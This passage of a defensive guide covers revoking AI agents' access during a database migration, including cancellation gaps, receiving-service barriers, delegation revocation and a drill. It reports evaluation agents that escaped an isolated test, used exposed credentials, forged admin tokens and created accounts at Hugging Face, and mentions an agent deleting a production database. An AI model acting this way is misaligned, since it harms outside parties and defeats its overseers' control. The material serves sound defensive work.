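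During the migration, the company would want to know if a legitimate agent triggered the alarm, even though it would be a false alarm in the sense that there was no attacker. An agent that has a valid credential and uses another one it happened to find is doing what the PocketOS agent did before it deleted the production database. A decoy key in a configuration file on the migration's machine would catch that behaviour before the agent reached a real key. The company should then suspend the run until somebody has looked at it, because an automatic 15-minute block would let a hijacked agent return at 23:15 even if nobody had examined the alarm.

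### Who decides

Automatic rules should be able to narrow a run's access or suspend the run, because a person may take half an hour to respond. Resuming a run, like reapproving it, should require a named person who can see the databases' own records. That person shouldn't always be the engineer, since she may be asleep or the attacker may be using her account.

OpenAI changed its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in what should have been an isolated environment. OpenAI's technical report describes an earlier alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents misusing an internal package server. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, and the activity continued until it overloaded the server on 4 July.

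Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds concerning activity. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the work. Pausing by default makes sense when it causes little disruption, but the two periods add up to an hour, in which the migration's agents could make 7,200 calls. For agents reading customer data, it would be safer to suspend first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

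### Revocation in the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI first revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, before the intrusion, and took the compromised server offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began exploiting a different weakness to reach the internet. They found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and used some of them in the intrusion. Revoking the old credentials had not stopped the agents from finding new ones.

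The agents had also obtained a key that the package server used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents running on another model found a stored copy of the key and used it to create a new administrator token. Revoking tokens one at a time can't stop this, because anyone with the signing key can make another. The issuer has to replace the key, which invalidates every token signed with it. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Those accounts would have outlasted any of the agents' original credentials.

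Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens, then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

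The two companies shared information only afterwards. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered its own agents were responsible.

Companies can send each other revocation events through the Shared Signals Framework, so Okta, which sells identity software, overstates the gap when it argues that organisations have no standard way to receive these signals. Okta cites the fact that Cloudflare learned of the theft three days after Drift's tokens were revoked. However, companies have to set up the subscription in advance, and they can't do that for a credential that neither expects an agent to have. The inventory should therefore also list an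 emergency contact at each outside issuer.

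## Checking that access has ended

At 23:30 on Monday, the person on call confirms that somebody has hijacked the migration, and revokes its grant and all five access tokens. The issuer reports success, but its report covers only its own records. One of the databases may not have received the revocation, and some of the work the agents started may no longer depend on their credentials, so somebody has to check what the databases still accept.

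### What can outlast a credential

An agent uses a credential to start things, and revoking the credential doesn't necessarily end them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list many possible leftovers, including timers, reservations, retries and webhooks (addresses that a service calls when something happens). These are the ones that matter most for the migration:

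| What remains | Why revocation can miss it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A derived credential | Another issuer created it, or the issuer doesn't link it to the original | Revoking it separately |
| A queued or scheduled job | It runs under the scheduler's own account and presents no token | Deleting it from the queue or scheduler |
| A cached permission | The service saved an earlier answer and doesn't ask again | Clearing the cache, or waiting for it to expire |
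| An open connection | The service checked the login only when the connection opened | Closing the connection |
| A call in progress | The service checked permission before the revocation and finishes the work afterwards | A second check at the moment of writing |

Scheduled jobs are easy to forget. Suppose that at 22:50 the hijacked agent set the new database to export the customer table at 03:00. The database's scheduler runs the job under its own account, so the export still runs three and a half hours after the revocation. The engineer could have prevented this by leaving the permission to schedule jobs out of the grant, as she did with the permission to create accounts.

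An open connection can keep working after the token used to open it has expired. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, checks a login when a program connects. If an administrator then disables the account, the program can't connect again, but its existing connection keeps working until somebody closes it. Removing the account's permission to use a table takes effect sooner, because PostgreSQL checks that permission at every query. With SSH, which administrators use to run commands on other machines, deleting a user's key from a server also prevents new logins but leaves open sessions running. If the migration's databases checked tokens only at connection, each agent could connect at 08:00 on Monday with a one-hour token and keep working for 36 hours.

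A call already in progress when access is revoked leaves a much smaller gap. A database might check a sub-agent's permission, start writing a large batch, and finish a few seconds after the revocation. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) recommends that the service check permission in the same operation that makes the change permanent. Checking only that the table is in its expected state isn't enough, because permission can be revoked without the table changing. The gap hardly matters for one batch of copied rows, but it would matter for the final switch to the new database, which affects every customer at once.

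### Cancelling the task

Stopping an agent may not end the work it started, because a cancellation is often only a request. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, a server can answer a slow tool call with a task identifier and do the work in the background. If the agent's software later asks the server to cancel the task, the server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work. The task may still show "working" after the acknowledgement, and it may end as "completed" if the work finishes first. The protocol's table of statuses includes the words "not always honored" in its entry for "cancelled".

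The extension also lets the agent's software delete all its data about a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation, but an investigator needs the task's identifier to look up what happened. The migration's broker should therefore keep every task identifier and continue checking each task until it reaches a final status. The tool server reports that status itself, so somebody should also compare it with the databases' records.

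Agent frameworks have similar gaps. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six of them, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, without a language model, so the results depended only on the framework. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a worker thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The same tool written in Python's asynchronous style stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tried it, but an asynchronous tool in the JavaScript version of LangGraph did not stop. Whether cancelling a run stops a tool can therefore depend on how the tool was programmed, which the person cancelling may not know.

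Timeout behavior varied more. In three frameworks, an action took effect after the caller had received a timeout. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action finished. OpenAI's SDK didn't allow a timeout on a tool it couldn't interrupt, so the developer at least learns about the problem in advance.

Pausing a run can also fail to stop all its actions. Five of the six frameworks can ask a person to approve an action. In all five, a parallel action took effect while the run waited for the answer, so a refusal came too late to prevent it. Khan observed this in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models. On an independent benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time, so this problem is probably less common in everyday use. It is still another reason to withhold credentials from a suspended run.

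Moving to more reliable software solves only part of this problem. Temporal, an engine that keeps long jobs running through crashes, did not repeat completed actions in Khan's tests, but it can deliver a cancellation only to a task that sends regular progress signals. A task that sent no signals completed its action after the cancellation, while the same task stopped when it sent them.

Khan proposes routing every action through a gate outside the framework that refuses actions from a cancelled run. The gate blocked every failure in the tests and added about a millisecond to each write. It can't block an action that reaches a service by another route, so it depends on the same complete inventory as every other control.

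### A barrier at the receiving service

Zhu and Wang tested how well each measure works on its own. In their experiment, a worker program schedules an action and reports that it is ready. The controller then cancels the task, and the worker acknowledges the cancellation but sends the action anyway. The tests differ only in the controller's other measures.

| What the controller does | Runs | What happens to the scheduled action |
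|---|---|---|
| Cancels the task | 2 | The receiving service accepts it both times |
| Also stops the issuer from creating or widening any authority under the grant | 1 | The receiving service accepts it |
| Also puts a barrier at the receiving service | 2 | The receiving service refuses it both times |

Stopping the issuer does not end access, because the worker already has the authority it needs. The barrier is a lasting instruction to the receiving service to refuse anything that depends on the old grant. It still worked when the researchers restarted the system, and when a second program tried to act on information it had loaded before the revocation.

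The barrier also settles how to treat calls that arrive at almost the same moment as the revocation. The issuer's clock and a database's clock may disagree by a second, so comparing their times could put a call on the wrong side of the revocation. Zhu and Wang instead use the receiving service's own order of events. The database issues a receipt for any call it accepted before installing the barrier and refuses any call that comes later. The investigator then has a complete list of the calls that got through after the revocation, instead of an estimate.

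The evidence comes from 17 test cases, all run on one computer with no network, cloud provider or real credentials. Each action was only an entry in a file. All 17 cases came out as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that they had falsified. As with their prototype for self-modifying agents, the results show that the rules are consistent, but not that any commercial database or queue can apply them. The engineer would have to ask her suppliers whether their products can.

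### From the issuer to the last effect

A barrier works only at the services that have installed it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the path of a revocation into six stages, numbered C0 to C5:

- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The issuer's event sender puts a signed notice in its queue.
- **C2:** A receiver acknowledges the notice.
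- **C3:** The receiver checks the notice and stores it.
- **C4:** Every gateway that the receiver serves starts refusing the agent and returns a receipt.
- **C5:** No forbidden effect occurs during a set period of observation.

Treating C2 or C3 as the end is unsafe, but administrators may well do so because those are the stages their software reports. Liu and colleagues show the problem by comparing two incidents that are identical through C3. After that, every gateway refuses the agent in one incident, while in the other a gateway misses the notice and lets a call through. Anyone who looks only at the first four stages can't tell which incident they are in.

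The main experiment created the second situation on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent a signed notice to two receivers, each serving four gateways. The test then replayed 225 calls through the eight gateways. Each call, if it got through, would create a file or a database row. Separate programs counted the files and rows, so the results didn't depend on the gateways' own reports.

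With everything working, the gateways refused all 225 calls. Liu and colleagues then added a firewall rule that stopped the second receiver from contacting its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged the notice and stored it. Its four gateways never received the notice and accepted all 112 calls assigned to them, all of which took effect. When the researchers removed the rule, the gateways refused all calls again. The numbers were the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines.

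The researchers induced this fault deliberately and decided beforehand which gateways would handle which calls. That arrangement determined the share of calls that took effect, just under 50%, so the figure doesn't indicate how often revocations fail in the field, which nobody seems to have measured. The experiment does show that half the gateways can fail completely to stop the agent even when the revocation has been acknowledged and a notice stored.

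A further test used a live agent, which could react to refusals. The agent worked on ten tasks involving files and a PostgreSQL database, doing each task twice under each condition. After the agent made its first tool call, the test ended the agent's session at Keycloak.

| | Normal delivery | Partial delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31, all refused | 344, all accepted |
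| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The agent made fewer calls when some were refused because it soon gave up. These figures aren't rates from real deployments either. The agent used one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and succeeded in only 4 of the 60 test runs, even though 20 of those runs involved no revocation. A more capable agent might do more damage under partial delivery, or look harder for a way around a refusal.

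Periodic polling would not have repaired the missed notice in this case, because once the receiver had acknowledged the notice, Keycloak counted it as delivered and no longer offered it to anyone who polled. Liu and colleagues recommend starting the repair when a gateway's receipt is missing. For the migration, this means that both databases should confirm each revocation to the broker, and the broker should resend the notice and alert somebody if either confirmation is late.

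### Ended, not ended or unknown

Zhu and Wang allow three answers to the question of whether access has ended:

- **Ended:** every listed service has its barrier, and somebody has accounted for every pending job, message and derived credential.
- **Not ended:** there is evidence of something that can still act, or of an effect that a service accepted after its barrier.
- **Unknown:** some of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

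If any activity is still detected, the answer is "not ended", even if other systems can't be checked. This applies, for example, when the new database has a live export job and the old database isn't responding. Waiting doesn't improve an answer of "unknown", because data could be copied undetected during an hour in which a database doesn't respond. For some services, the answer may always be "unknown". If an outside tool can't list its pending work, install a barrier or give a reliable expiry time, nobody can show that it has finished.

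Even if each service accurately reports that it has nothing pending, the run may not have ended. Suppose the migration moves some tables as files. The export service reports that its outgoing queue is empty, then sends a file. The import service reports that its incoming queue is empty, then receives the file. Both reports were true when made, yet the file arrives after the company has declared the run over. Zhu and Wang avoid this by giving every transfer its own identifier and matching each one sent with a record of its arrival, rejection or expiry.

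Liu and colleagues measured the errors a company makes when it accepts less evidence, using eight test cases of which only one was a genuine completion. Treating a stored notice as completion gave seven false results. Requiring receipts from every gateway still gave five, because a receipt doesn't show whether an effect occurred or whether the observation period had ended. Their full rule, which also requires independent evidence about effects, gave none. They designed the cases themselves, so the comparison shows which mistakes are possible more than how common they are.

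The monitor also keeps its record of any violation even after the gateways have applied the revocation. If the new database accepts 60 calls and then confirms the revocation, access has ended, but the company still has to investigate those calls.

Access can end even if the company has not undone what the agent did before the barrier. Some programs may also keep running because they have permission from another source.

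### Sub-agents with two sources of authority

Suppose the company has a checking agent that compares copied records with the originals. The migration's main agent uses it to verify tables, and the finance team's invoice agent uses it to verify payments. If the company revokes access for every agent that the main agent has delegated to, the checking agent stops, and so does the finance team's work.

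Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking the delegation instead of the agent. Let *G* be the map of who has delegated to whom, *e* the delegation that the company is withdrawing, and reach the set of agents that an unbroken chain of delegations connects to a trusted starting point. Then:

agents that lose access = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

The checking agent is in both sets because the chain through the invoice agent is intact, so it should lose only the access the migration gave it, such as permission to read the customer tables. A sub-agent that worked only for the migration is missing from the second set and loses all its access.

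The researchers compared this rule with others on workflows they ran in LangGraph. In all 320 cases where the sub-agent had a second source of authority, their rule kept it working, while revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it. These results follow directly from the definitions, and the workflows were controlled examples, so the counts mainly confirm that the software implements the formula correctly.

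If the checking agent passes work to an outside supplier's agent, a revocation that covers only the company's own records will miss the supplier's agent. This happened in all 880 test cases where the affected agents spanned more than one organisation.

The second concerns revoking several delegations at once, as a company would in an emergency. If the company withdraws only the migration's delegation, the checking agent keeps its access through finance, and if it withdraws only finance's, the agent keeps its access through the migration. A program that checks each withdrawal separately and combines the results reports that no agent loses access, even though withdrawing both leaves the checking agent with no valid source. In tests on random maps, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The program has to remove all the withdrawn delegations first and then check which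 agents are still connected.

The formula assumes that either source alone is enough. If the checking agent needs approval from both teams, losing either approval should stop it. When one is enough, Zhu and Wang add a safeguard that lets the agent continue a piece of work only after the system has formally moved that work to the other grant, with no wider permissions than before. Otherwise, work that the hijacked migration started could continue in the finance team's name.

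A valid second source of access also does not show that the sub-agent is safe. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested this in a smart home. A planning agent gave a household assistant a schedule with a corrupted entry, which the assistant then used to control a lamp. When an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, and the planner's output was blocked, the assistant still sent 13 wrong commands per run. It sent the same number with no response to the alert, because it had already read the schedule and its own permissions were valid.

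Blunter responses protected the lamp, but stopping the whole team ended the assistant's service, and blocking every device also stopped an unrelated automation agent. *Airlock* records what each agent has read, and it stopped the incorrect commands without interrupting the automation agent. However, Zhan and colleagues told their system which output was bad, which a company may not know during an incident.

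After a suspected hijacking, the company should let the checking agent continue only if it has used nothing from the migration's main agent since the hijacking began. If nobody can confirm this, suspending the checking agent for an hour is better than trusting its second source of authority. If the migration has simply finished, this doubt doesn't arise, and the company should revoke only the delegation.

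### A revocation drill

A company can find out most of this before an incident. The engineer should hold the drill during a trial migration, using copies of both databases filled with invented customer records. If the trial starts at 14:00, hour 20 falls at 10:00 the next morning, when people are at work. By then the agents have made 144,000 calls and replaced their tokens many times, so the drill tests a run that is well under way. The 24-hour approval still has four hours left, so its expiry can't cause a refusal.

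Both databases in this example check for revocations every five seconds, and the company wants all access to end within ten.

1. List every enforcement point in the inventory. Include each copy of a database that accepts calls independently, and the issuer, which accepts or refuses renewals.
2. Save a copy of each of the five access tokens and the refresh token for a small test program. The broker replaces one-hour tokens within 40 minutes, so each access token has at least 20 minutes left.
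3. Open a connection to each database with each token and leave it open. Schedule a harmless job in the new database for 10:30 that writes one row to a test table.
4. At 09:59, make a harmless call at every enforcement point with every token that should work there. Read a test row from the old database and write a numbered one to the new database. Every call should succeed.
5. At 10:00, revoke the grant and all five access tokens. Leave the agents running.
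6. Repeat the calls every second, through both the open connections and new ones. Try to renew with the refresh token. Make the same calls with an unrelated credential that should still work.
7. List the pending work at every service, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, backups and background tasks at tool servers. The 10:30 job should be on the list. Leave it there to see whether the database runs it.
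8. Count the new rows and read the databases' own logs, using an account that the agents can't reach.
9. Keep watching until 11:05, which is after the scheduled job and after the last access token would have expired anyway.
10. For each enforcement point, record the time from the revocation to the last accepted call. Then delete the saved tokens.

The result of the drill is the longest time that any database kept accepting calls after the revocation. Suppose the old database accepts its last call after four seconds and the new one after five. A second copy of the new database, which takes over when the first is busy, never checks for revocations and accepts calls until the last token expires at 10:37. The result is therefore 37 minutes, in which a hijacked agent making two calls a second could make 4,440 calls.

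| | Pass | False pass |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Every enforcement point refuses every token within 10 seconds, on open and new connections | The token had already expired, or never covered the test table |
| Renewal | The issuer refuses the refresh token, and the broker supplies no new access tokens | The issuer was down |
| Pending work | The list includes the planted job, and the database refuses to run it | The queue was empty, but a message was on its way; a task showed "cancelled" |
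| Effects | The databases' own records show no changes under the grant after the first 10 seconds | The agents' logs show no activity |
| Other work | The unrelated credential works throughout | A general outage caused the refusals |
| Observation | Somebody watches until 11:05 | The drill ended at the first refusal |

A check can also pass falsely if the agent stops making calls. In three of the 20 normal-delivery runs of Liu, Yu and Zhang's live-agent test, the agent made no further calls after the revocation, so those runs didn't show whether the gateways would have refused one. The drill avoids this by using a test program that keeps making calls.

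The easiest mistake is probably testing too few enforcement points. If a service spreads calls at random over eight gateways and one of them has missed the revocation, there is a 67% chance that three test calls will all go to the other seven. The engineer should send a test call to each gateway directly instead of through the shared address that the agents use.

If the planted job runs at 10:30, the company's revocation doesn't reach the scheduler. The company can add a barrier there or name somebody to delete scheduled jobs by hand during an incident. If a supplier can't say what its service still has pending, the engineer should record the result for that service as "unknown" and either keep the service out of the real migration or give it only what the company can accept losing. She should repeat the drill after any change to the issuer, the broker or the databases, since a new copy of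 a database can start accepting calls even if nobody has configured it to check for revocations.
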